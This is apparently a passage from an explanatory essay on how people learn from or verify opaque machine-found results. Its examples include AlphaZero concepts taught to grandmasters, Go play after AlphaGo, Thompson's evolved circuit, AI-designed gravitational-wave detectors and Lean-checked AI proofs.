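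Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero learned late by comparing two versions of it, 75 points apart on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, and keeping positions where the two favoured different moves. They focused on two deep layers of the network, because AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity there than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, the activity from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games.

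This search yields many vectors, and some of them describe familiar ideas or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only the concepts that they could teach to another network:

1. They collected positions in which the vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one, and split them at random into a teaching set and a test set.
2. As the student, they took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of positions.
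3. They trained the student to imitate the final version's preferences on the teaching set.
4. They counted how often the student chose the final version's move on the test set.

Other students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. Fifty passes through a small set of concept positions brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

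Schut and colleagues then tested each vector for novelty. They rebuilt it from the main directions of activity in AlphaZero's games, then from those in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error. This is a weaker condition than being absent from human play. Because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, AlphaZero's directions would probably fit them a little better even where a grandmaster would recognise the idea.

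The teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000.

### A queen retreat and a provoked pawn

The paper's main example is a position in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1, on White's back row, and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This slow plan relieves the pressure on the black king and gives Black time to reorganise, but by AlphaZero's calculation it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that the grandmaster who was given this puzzle chose the rook capture.

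A strong player can follow the plan once someone has pointed it out, but has no rule for when to look for it. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any such label oversimplifies.

Another of their puzzles is easier to explain. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put it on g5, where it attacks a knight. Black drives it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference is that Black's pawn has moved from h7 to h6, which leaves the king less protected. A few moves later White gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White stands better after this exchange, but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

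Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. They linked the vector to the known chess ideas of gaining space and recapturing material, but these are too general to guide a player's moves. The grandmaster who studied the concept still went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

### What four grandmasters can show

The four participants had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, then attempted new ones on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

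| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right if the last round had contained 16 puzzles.)

This procedure tests learnability almost directly, because it measures whether seeing some of AlphaZero's plans helps a person predict later ones. All four players improved. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely on the ten concepts where performance changed, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about one time in nine.

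Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors from zero. That standard error is too small for their own counts. With eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles, it must be at least 0.3, even if the individual changes are as even as possible. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still some evidence of improvement.

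It is less clear what the players learned. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds, which guards against the later puzzles being easier by design but not against players improving through practice. After studying a dozen positions where the natural move is wrong, a player may start distrusting natural moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that champions look for unobvious ideas anyway. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before the final round could have settled this. The researchers ran this comparison on the student networks but not on the players. Champions have little time to spare, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It also did not test whether the players remembered the ideas a month later or won more games with them.

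### What the teachability filter throws away

The filter imposes a small version of the requirement that work be understandable, because it keeps an idea only if another player can learn it from examples. It rejects 97.6 per cent of ideas. This did not weaken AlphaZero's play in the study, because the filter decided only which ideas the grandmasters saw, and AlphaZero went on using its whole network. Its play could be weaker if it had to choose moves using only the teachable ideas.

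Nobody has measured how much playing strength would be lost without the discarded vectors. Their number is a poor guide, since a thousand of them might add less strength than one that passed. Researchers could measure the loss in Elo points by suppressing the discarded vectors in the network and playing matches against the intact version. The nearest available figure is the 75-point gap between the two versions of AlphaZero, at which the stronger would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker. That gap combines the effects of everything the later version had learned by then, teachable or not.

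The discarded concepts also probably failed for different reasons. Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6 per cent to the rule for choosing a student, which requires an earlier version of the network that does badly on the concept. A concept could therefore fail because every available version had already mastered it. Others probably failed because they reflected chance features of a single position. Useful knowledge that is too hard to pass on accounts for only some of the discarded concepts, and may account for few of them.

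The student is also a poor substitute for a person. It shares the teacher's architecture and much of its training, so it may learn concepts that no person could. A grandmaster with years of chess theory might also understand an idea that the network fails to learn. And the search could only find concepts that correspond to a single direction in one layer, so any that AlphaZero stores in a more complex form never reached the filtering stage.

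Evidence on how far strong chess networks depart from human ideas is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers can read many human concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it never saw a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network of grandmaster strength. Researchers could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. This suggests that the strongest play depends on something other than textbook concepts. But people may still be able to learn concepts missing from the textbooks, as the grandmasters' results suggest.

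### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers far more data, because a whole profession began studying with superhuman programs at about the same time. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a superhuman program, estimated the chance of winning after each player's move and after its own preferred move. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's move would win 52 per cent of the time and the player's 49 per cent, the player's move scores 97.

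Average quality barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won and other superhuman programs followed. Shin and colleagues also marked the first move in each game that produced a sequence no professional in their records had played before. Their regression allows for differences between players and between stages of the game, and gives these scores relative to ordinary moves in the earlier period:

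| Kind of move | Before superhuman programs | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

Each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move means a player now gives away about 18 fewer points of winning chances in the opening. Opponents have improved as well, so players do not win more often as a result.

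New moves also began to appear earlier in the game, and Shin and colleagues suggest that this novelty helped to improve play. The figures support a weaker claim. Before AlphaGo, new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than ordinary ones, and afterwards they were still 0.09 points worse. Each game also has only one such move, so these moves directly account for about 3 per cent of the total improvement. Their indirect effect could be larger, because a new move takes the rest of the game into unfamiliar positions.

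Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. The roughly 60 per cent of players' moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved, as did replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best line. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21 about 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence with no precedent. Human play became more novel after 2016, even when the researchers counted 600,000 moves from a program playing itself as part of the historical record.

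These tests make it unlikely that memorisation explains the whole rise. A player could still have memorised a program's second choice, which would count as different from its best move. KataGo also resembles the programs the players studied with, so it may overrate the style they adopted. This bias can hardly explain the whole rise, since KataGo is much stronger than any person.

Quality in the first ten moves rose slightly in the 1980s and then fell back. Shin and colleagues speculate that professionals found better openings, didn't recognize how good they were, and went back to worse ones. Players who can use a program to confirm that a discovery is good have less reason to abandon it.

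The gains were uneven across players. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared about 750,000 professional moves, made before and after the first public release of such a program, with a program's solutions. After the release, players made fewer errors and their worst mistakes became less serious, especially early in the game. Younger players gained more than older ones. MIT FutureTech's *Standing on the Shoulders of AI* (2023) describes a related study of 69,974 games from 2003 to 2021, which found that the programs changed the opening patterns of highly skilled players most. The researchers attribute this to the programs not explaining their moves, which left only top professionals able to work out the reasons.

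The same study found that players' opening patterns became less diverse even as novelty rose. Both can happen because players can leave the old patterns and still converge on the ones the programs play most often. Learning from a superhuman program may therefore have a drawback for the learners, who lose some of the variety from which new ideas might have come.

### Seeing the moves and seeing the analysis

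For more than a year after AlphaGo's victory, most professionals could study its games but could not use the program to analyze other positions. Open-source programs of similar strength then let them enter any position and see candidate moves, estimated chances of winning and likely continuations. If access to this analysis matters, play should have improved more after these tools arrived.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study by Shin and two co-authors, tested this on 1.3 million moves by professional Go players. It measured the gap between their moves and a superhuman program's, so a negative effect means that players improved. The control group was players in military service. While players could see only AlphaGo's moves, the effect was −0.076, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Once players could inspect a program's analysis,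 it was −0.278.

Players improved more when they could see the analysis. The control group helps to rule out changes that affected all professionals alike, but comparing dates can't separate the effect of the analysis from other differences between the two periods. By the later period, players had had more time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. They could also use the tools to practice as much as they liked on positions of their own choosing, which might have helped even without the continuations. The best test would be to give one group a program's bare answers and another the full analysis, for the same positions and number of hours.

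The "analysis" here consisted only of moves and probabilities, so a professional had to supply the reasons, much as the grandmasters had to infer a concept from AlphaZero's continuations. Programs may now be able to help with this too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes from AI researchers, points to models that explain their moves in English and suggests that this could speed up human learning. Research that began before AlphaGo has tried to find out, in simpler settings, whether such explanations do speed up learning.

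### Donald Michie's demand

The British AI pioneer Donald Michie argued in 1988 that researchers should judge a learning program by more than its own performance, and he proposed three criteria. A program meets the *weak* criterion if it uses data to do better on later data. It meets the *strong* criterion if it can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the *ultra-strong* criterion if people can also use that statement to perform better than they would after studying only the same data.

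AlphaZero easily meets the weak criterion but fails the strong one because its knowledge is stored in network weights. An evolved Python program meets the strong criterion. The ultra-strong criterion concerns whether people can use the result, so even FunSearch's obscure bin-packing formula might pass, since someone with a calculator could follow it and pack better than before without knowing why it works or when it will fail. The short rule with two thresholds would pass more convincingly because people can apply it in their heads.

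Michie's criterion also requires a comparison with people who had the data but no help, a control that the grandmaster study lacked. Experiments on the criterion have included this control, though on much easier tasks. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) used a system that learns short logical rules from examples. People who saw only the examples could not work out the relation behind them, but those given the system's rule could apply it correctly. Some ideas are therefore hard for people to find but easy to understand, and the case for requiring legibility is strongest for these.

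Help from a program can also make people play worse. In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a simple two-player game, some with machine-learned rules and some without. People given rules within certain limits of complexity played better than those who practiced unaided, while people given rules outside those limits played worse. The researchers proposed that a rule must be simple enough for a person to learn and must take less mental effort to follow than working out a move without it. In a later experiment by the same group, people did better when they were taught simpler concepts first.

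In the most relevant recent test, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), a language model turned learned logic programs into plain English. Judges, most of them also language models, rated these explanations above hand-written templates. But people who studied the explanations did not improve significantly, and the researchers suspect that long answers overwhelmed them on fairly simple problems. Judges' ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what readers can do after studying an explanation.

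In chess and Go, the standard was that some of the best players in the world could learn the programs' ideas from examples and analysis. Meeting it did not weaken the programs, because people studied them afterwards and nobody restricted their play. Confining them to teachable ideas might lower their Elo ratings, but no one has measured by how much. Human play improved with better tools. Professional Go players had improved little in 66 years, but within a few years of being able to consult a superhuman program, they were choosing better moves, even in positions that no one had played before.

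## Circuits and physics experiments designed without regard to human understanding

AlphaZero's moves can look strange, but they follow rules that every chess player knows. In engineering, a search can also ignore the conventions that make a design readable. Adrian Thompson deliberately let a search do this with an electronic circuit at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. More recently, physicists have used a similarly free search to design gravitational-wave detectors. In both cases, people tried to understand the results only afterwards.

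### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Engineers keep circuits understandable by splitting them into parts, restricting how the parts can affect each other, and doing the same inside each part. Digital circuits usually also have a clock, a regular pulse that makes the parts change state in step, so that every voltage has time to settle to a clear 0 or 1. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, searched for a circuit without following any of these rules.

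He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. The search used one corner of the chip, which had 100 cells connected to their neighbours. In that corner, 1,800 bits set what each cell did and where its signals went, which allows about $10^{542}$ settings. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

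Telling the tones apart is easy with a clock, because a circuit can count the ticks in each cycle of the tone. Thompson supplied no clock or outside timing components. Each cell reacts within about 5 nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds to repeat, and many people thought 100 cells could not do the job.

The search resembled the ones that evolve readable programs, except that it tested every candidate on the real chip:

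1. It started with 50 random strings of bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order.
3. It scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltage for the two tones.
4. It kept the best string and bred 49 more, mostly from high scorers, with an average of 2.7 random changes in each.

Thompson's earlier experiments, which scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. Evolution needed a score that rewarded very small improvements.

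The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. Some of the intermediate waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer", because the cells were not settling to 0 or 1. The last stray spikes in the output disappeared at around generation 4,100. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent playing tones to the circuits.

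### Cells that mattered without being connected

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson fixed them at constant values one at a time and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. Fixing one in the top left corner added only stray pulses or a short delay, but fixing another badly damaged the circuit, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

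The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip had stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When he warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output flickered during the 10 kHz tone. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5°C, it flickered during the 1 kHz tone. Without a clock, the circuit could measure time only by the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

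Thompson then loaded the final population of circuits into a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another circuit came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Performance also dropped when researchers loaded the circuit onto another chip of the same model.

Later analysis explained much of the circuit, but not how it measures the time the input stays high. The output changes only when the input wave falls from high to low. While the input is high, every loop in the circuit freezes within about 20 nanoseconds, and power use drops to its idle level. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high, which is 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. Something in the chip therefore tracks the elapsed time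 while nothing is switching. The analysts ruled out hidden pulses and heating. Their best guess was a slow change of charge somewhere in the silicon, but neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect.

They did explain the later steps, in which the trace of elapsed time sets the starting point of an oscillation in one group of cells and the other cells turn that oscillation into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie along the path of these signals and seem to matter because they slightly change the delays.

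### What the small size was worth

Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the evolved circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong. He doesn't compare it with a conventional circuit. An engineer without a clock could make one from a short loop of cells and count its ticks. At 10 nanoseconds a tick, the 50-microsecond half-cycle of the faster tone lasts 5,000 ticks, which takes a 13-bit counter. At a few cells per bit, the whole circuit would need around 50 cells. By this rough estimate, the evolved circuit used more than half as many cells as a conventional one, and the task was artificially hard because the clock had been taken away.

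The loss of robustness was more serious. Even a very small circuit is no use in a product if it works only on one particular patch of silicon and within a ten-degree temperature range. Part of that loss may have been avoidable, because the score used to select circuits did not include robustness. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, which he thought might produce a circuit that worked on any chip of that type.

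The rules that make a digital circuit readable also make it work on every chip. If each voltage has time to settle to 0 or 1, small differences between chips do not matter, and nobody has to test for each one. The circuits from Thompson's search lacked both readability and this reliability across chips, and he proposed to regain the reliability through testing.

### Searching for gravitational-wave detectors

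A passing gravitational wave very slightly stretches and squeezes space. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) in the United States detects this by sending laser light along two perpendicular four-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better detector layouts by computer in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), which *Physical Review X* published in 2025.

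By one count, a laser, two detectors and five mirrors or beamsplitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) can be arranged in about 2.6 million layouts. With eight mirrors or beamsplitters instead of five, the number exceeds a billion. Each layout also has distances, reflectivities and laser powers to set.

Adding a mirror is an all-or-nothing change, which makes it hard to improve a layout gradually. The researchers therefore started with a grid in which each cell holds a beamsplitter surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so a program can move between layouts by adjusting numbers a little at a time. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 such numbers, and a five-by-five grid has 463.

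Let $S(f)$ be a detector's noise at frequency $f$ divided by its response to a gravitational wave. The program tries to minimise

$$\int_{f_0}^{f_1}\log S(f)\,df+\alpha P_{\text{optics}}+\beta P_{\text{sensor}},$$

where $f_0$ to $f_1$ is the band of interest. The two penalties $P$ rise steeply when too much laser power passes through the optical elements or reaches the light sensors. A simulator called Finesse works out $S$ at 100 frequencies. When the researchers used fewer, the search returned useless designs with narrow resonances at exactly the frequencies being tested.

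The search program, Urania, runs about a thousand of these optimisations in parallel and also tries removing elements that do not affect the score. It used roughly 1.5 million processor-hours. As a baseline, the researchers used LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, with its more than 50 settings tuned separately for each band. A design that beats this baseline must therefore do so through a better layout.

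| Target | Band | Best gain over tuned Voyager | Best gain over original Voyager | Designs that beat tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times | 6.8 times | 7 |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times | 9.5 times | 10 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times | 5.0 times | 3 |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times | 9.0 times | 39 |

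These are the largest gains in each band, and the average gains are smaller. On average, the best supernova design is 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager, and the best design for neutron-star mergers is 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that is twice as sensitive can detect events twice as far away in every direction, so it covers eight times the volume of space. By this rule, the two designs should detect about 3.8 and 69 times as many events as the tuned Voyager.

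The paper reports 50 published designs, but the counts for the four targets add up to 59, which is also the number in its chart of the collection.

### Half a year of analysis

The first designs were a mess, and could be hundreds of kilometres across with thousands of elements. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari calls them "really not comprehensible by people". The researchers found ways to clean up the designs, then needed months to understand them. One design sends the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it. The team concluded that this probably relies on a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment. Adhikari estimates that the idea would have made LIGO 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive all along, a much smaller gain than those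 in the table.

The 2023 paper explains three designs, one for all-purpose use, one for supernovae and one for neutron-star mergers. Most of the designs the researchers examined have an unusual layout, with lasers feeding the arms from their far ends and a beamsplitter at the corner. This layout responds to a gravitational wave just as LIGO does, with one fewer quantity to control, and it resembles an arrangement the physicist Ronald Drever once proposed. The supernova design also contains mirrors weighing only 10 grams. Light pressure moves them, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. The researchers describe this as a new generalisation of a known effect, the optical spring.

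Krenn later gave a less confident account. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that after half a year of analysis the team could not see the big picture behind the designs. They could calculate what a design would do, by hand or with software, but could not explain why it worked. Both accounts can be true, because physicists can recognise the separate mechanisms in three designs and still lack a principle for choosing which other combinations to try.

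The design for neutron-star mergers was the least intuitive of the three, and the researchers accepted half the sensitivity to get a simpler version. Halving the sensitivity cuts the expected number of events to an eighth, from about 69 times the tuned Voyager's to about 9 times. This is the closest either case comes to measuring the performance lost to legibility, but simplicity would also make the detector easier to build, and the researchers do not separate the two benefits. People simplified this one design by hand, so a better method might lose less.

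Like Thompson's circuit, the designs also relied on things that the score left out. The simplified supernova and merger designs contained very short cavities, and the researchers found that heat would make their mirror coatings unacceptably noisy. They repeated the optimisation with a minimum cavity length of five metres instead of ten centimetres. The gains in the table do not count this noise, and the all-purpose design will not reach its full advantage at low frequencies until mirror coatings improve. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's group, lists other effects missing from the model, including heat in the mirror suspensions and noise from keeping the mirrors aligned. The researchers also tested what happened when they randomly shifted every setting in a design by up to one part in a thousand and then readjusted the lasers. Sensitivity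 dropped, but they judged the losses reasonable.

Finding new designs now takes much less time. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the slow simulator and checked its proposals with the real one. In a few hours, their method found better designs than the older optimiser did in five days. If understanding a design still takes months, faster searching mostly increases the number of designs that nobody has explained.

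### Programs that describe a whole family of experiments

Krenn's group had met this problem before in quantum optics, where its software designs tabletop experiments with light. An early program, MELVIN, produced designs that took days or weeks to understand, according to Scientific American. The group then read the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand something when they can see its consequences without exact calculation. In 2021 they introduced Theseus, which represents an experiment as a graph of points and lines and removes everything it can from the graph. People can usually understand its designs at once, and it is also orders of magnitude faster than MELVIN. This shows that the weeks spent working out MELVIN's designs were avoidable, but not that readability made the search faster, because the two programs differ in other ways too.

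Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, searched for short Python programs that each describe a whole family of experiments. They illustrate this with a program that draws a line and turns by $360/N$ degrees, $N$ times. It can draw any regular polygon, and a reader can see from the code how polygons work. They looked for experiments that create quantum states of several photons, where the states follow a pattern as the number of photons grows.

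Finding a program that produces given states is hard, but running a program to see which states it produces is easy. The researchers therefore generated 56 million random programs, ran each for the three smallest sizes, and trained a language model with 133 million parameters to predict the program from the three states. They tested the model on 20 families of states that interest physicists, spending four hours on each family to draw between 800 and 2,500 programs.

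The programs worked for six families, including two for which nobody had known a general rule. For eight families, no program got even the three given states right. For the remaining six, the best program matched all three but failed at larger sizes.

The search for readable programs succeeded for only six of 20 families, but nobody knows whether solutions exist for all the others, so the 14 failures can't all be attributed to the readability requirement. A direct search for one experiment at a time is fast for a few photons, but the computation it needs explodes as the number grows, whereas a correct program covers every size. Gragera Garcés (2026) notes in *Meta-design* that the researchers checked the new rules only by simulation and that nobody had yet built the experiments.

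### Whether it matters that nobody understands

The philosopher Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that scientists can often use an opaque system without losing rigour. He relies on an old distinction between how people arrive at an idea (the context of discovery) and their reasons for accepting it (the context of justification). If scientists only use a neural network's output to decide where to look, they can justify the finding by other means, so the network's opacity does not matter. It does matter if they present the output itself as the finding, because some of the reasons for believing it are then inside the network, where nobody can examine them.

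In one of his cases, researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot, called its signature, from the knot's geometric properties. The network was right 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for chance. Three of the geometric properties accounted for most of this success, and mathematicians used them to guess a formula. They found counterexamples, corrected the formula and proved it. The proof doesn't use the network, so nobody has to trust the network to accept the theorem.

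In Duede's other case, a neural network forecast the locations of earthquake aftershocks much better than existing theory did. It scored 0.85, against 0.583 for the theory, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By comparing its forecasts with known physical quantities, researchers found three that geophysicists had overlooked. They then had to justify the improved theory with separate evidence.

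In these examples, people end up with a theorem or theory they can read. Thompson's circuit and the detectors are different because people can understand the search method but not the product. The argument can still apply if someone can test the product independently. But Duede also holds that a good record on test data usually falls short of what scientific disciplines demand, so whether the argument applies depends on how much a test can establish.

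Whether people need to understand the circuit depends on the claim being made about it. Anyone with an oscilloscope can confirm that it tells the two tones apart in its own corner of the chip at 31°C, and an explanation would not add much. Tests also showed that it did worse on another chip. The claim that it will keep working for years is harder to check, because evolution tested each candidate for only five seconds at a time, and a circuit with feedback loops can run normally for a long time before it misbehaves. No practical test can rule that out. The later analysis came close, because it showed that the input resets every loop to a fixed state each time it goes high, which makes slow internal drift very unlikely. This partial understanding supported the claim in a way that testing could not, even though the timing mechanism was still unexplained.

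The detectors are a harder case for Duede, who requires the justification to be separate from the process that produced the idea. Krenn and Champion point out that outside tools can verify a design without relying on the search program. But the simulator that confirms the designs also scored them during the search, so the search will tend to favour designs that exploit whatever the simulator gets wrong or leaves out. People happened to catch two such problems, the narrow resonances and the noisy short cavities. An independent test means building a detector, and LIGO made its first detection more than 20 years after construction began. Independent evidence is easier to get by understanding the design. If physicists recognise that a strange design reduces noise in a way theory already supports, they have a reason to trust it that does not come from the simulator.

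Small experiments suit the argument better. Sören Arlt, then Krenn's student, used a successor to Theseus to look for a way of entangling two particles that had never interacted. The program's design was so unlike the standard one that Krenn was sure it was wrong, but a separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work. In December 2024, according to Quanta Magazine, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment and found that it worked.

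Tests are weakest for a program that covers an infinite family of designs, since nobody can test every member. Arlt and colleagues simulated their programs at only five sizes, and some that worked at the first three failed at a later one. To trust a program at every larger size, someone has to follow the pattern in the code and see that it continues, or supply a formal proof that it does.

In these cases the search could accept a design that nobody understood, and physicists and engineers worked on understanding the designs afterwards. The evolved circuit used 32 cells, but there was no conventional circuit to compare it with, and it did not work reliably on other chips. Simplifying one detector enough to explain it halved its sensitivity, which reduced the number of events it could detect by about seven-eighths. In quantum optics, the time needed to understand a design fell from weeks to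 almost nothing once the group changed how it represented experiments. For the detectors, months of work produced explanations of three of the 59 designs.

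## Machine-found proofs that computers have checked

The only quick way to test a strange detector design was to run the simulator that had guided the search for it. Mathematics has a better test, because a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in enough detail for a small program to check every step. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems, many with proofs in this form. Mathematicians could often be confident that a result was right long before any of them could explain it.

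### How Lean checks a proof

Most of these formal proofs use Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes a formal proof as one that reduces an argument to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
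    (ha : ∃ r, a = 2 * r) (hb : ∃ s, b = 2 * s) :
    ∃ t, a + b = 2 * t := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement that if $a$ is twice some number $r$ and $b$ is twice some number $s$, then $a+b=2t$ for some number $t$. The last three lines are the proof, which uses $r+s$ as $t$. The word `omega` calls a helper program that works out the remaining arithmetic. Lean turns all of this into elementary logical steps and passes them to its *kernel*, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from a fixed set of rules. The kernel would reject a bad proof, whether it came from a bug in `omega` or from a language model. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof.

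Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore read the statement and skip the proof, even if the proof runs to millions of lines. But the reader has to check the statement and the definitions behind it, because Lean can't check that they match what people meant. For example, the ternary Goldbach conjecture is that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. If a careless definition counted every odd number as prime, $1+1+(n-2)$ would be a sum of three "primes" for any such number $n$, and Lean would accept that as a proof. Lean also lets authors leave gaps or add their own axioms, although it can list both on request.

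A formal proof may also cover less than the paper that comes with it. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers about spaces that have the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which roughly means that calculus works differently on them. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The accepted proof does not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many such spaces.

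Until recently, turning an ordinary proof into a formal one was slow work for specialists. In early September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November they could do it in 30 hours. Reading those lines at five seconds each would take a person about nine years of full-time work. The startup Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages that nobody had fully understood. In the process, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

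### The local smoothing conjecture

Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991. It concerns waves that focus, like a circular ripple running inwards to its centre. Mathematicians measure how concentrated a wave is by adding up a high power of its height over all of space. Suppose a wave has height 1 over an area of 100 and later focuses to height 10 over an area of 1. The sum of the squares is 100 both times, but the sum of the fourth powers rises from 100 to 10,000. If the peak lasts for only a fiftieth of the time, the average over the whole period is 298. The conjecture is that averaging over time always removes at least a specified amount of the growth.

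The local smoothing conjecture implies other famous conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya in 2025. In *Rotating needles in space*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained the work that led to their solution for non-specialists. OpenAI's proof of local smoothing covers every dimension, so it also settles Kakeya in all of them.

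People had worked on local smoothing for decades. *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (2026), a note for specialists, describes an early method that gave the full effect in two dimensions only for powers above 74, whereas the conjecture starts at 4. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang completed the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model found a proof for all dimensions on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October. *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026) reports that outside experts had advised the company to release the model's own write-up directly.

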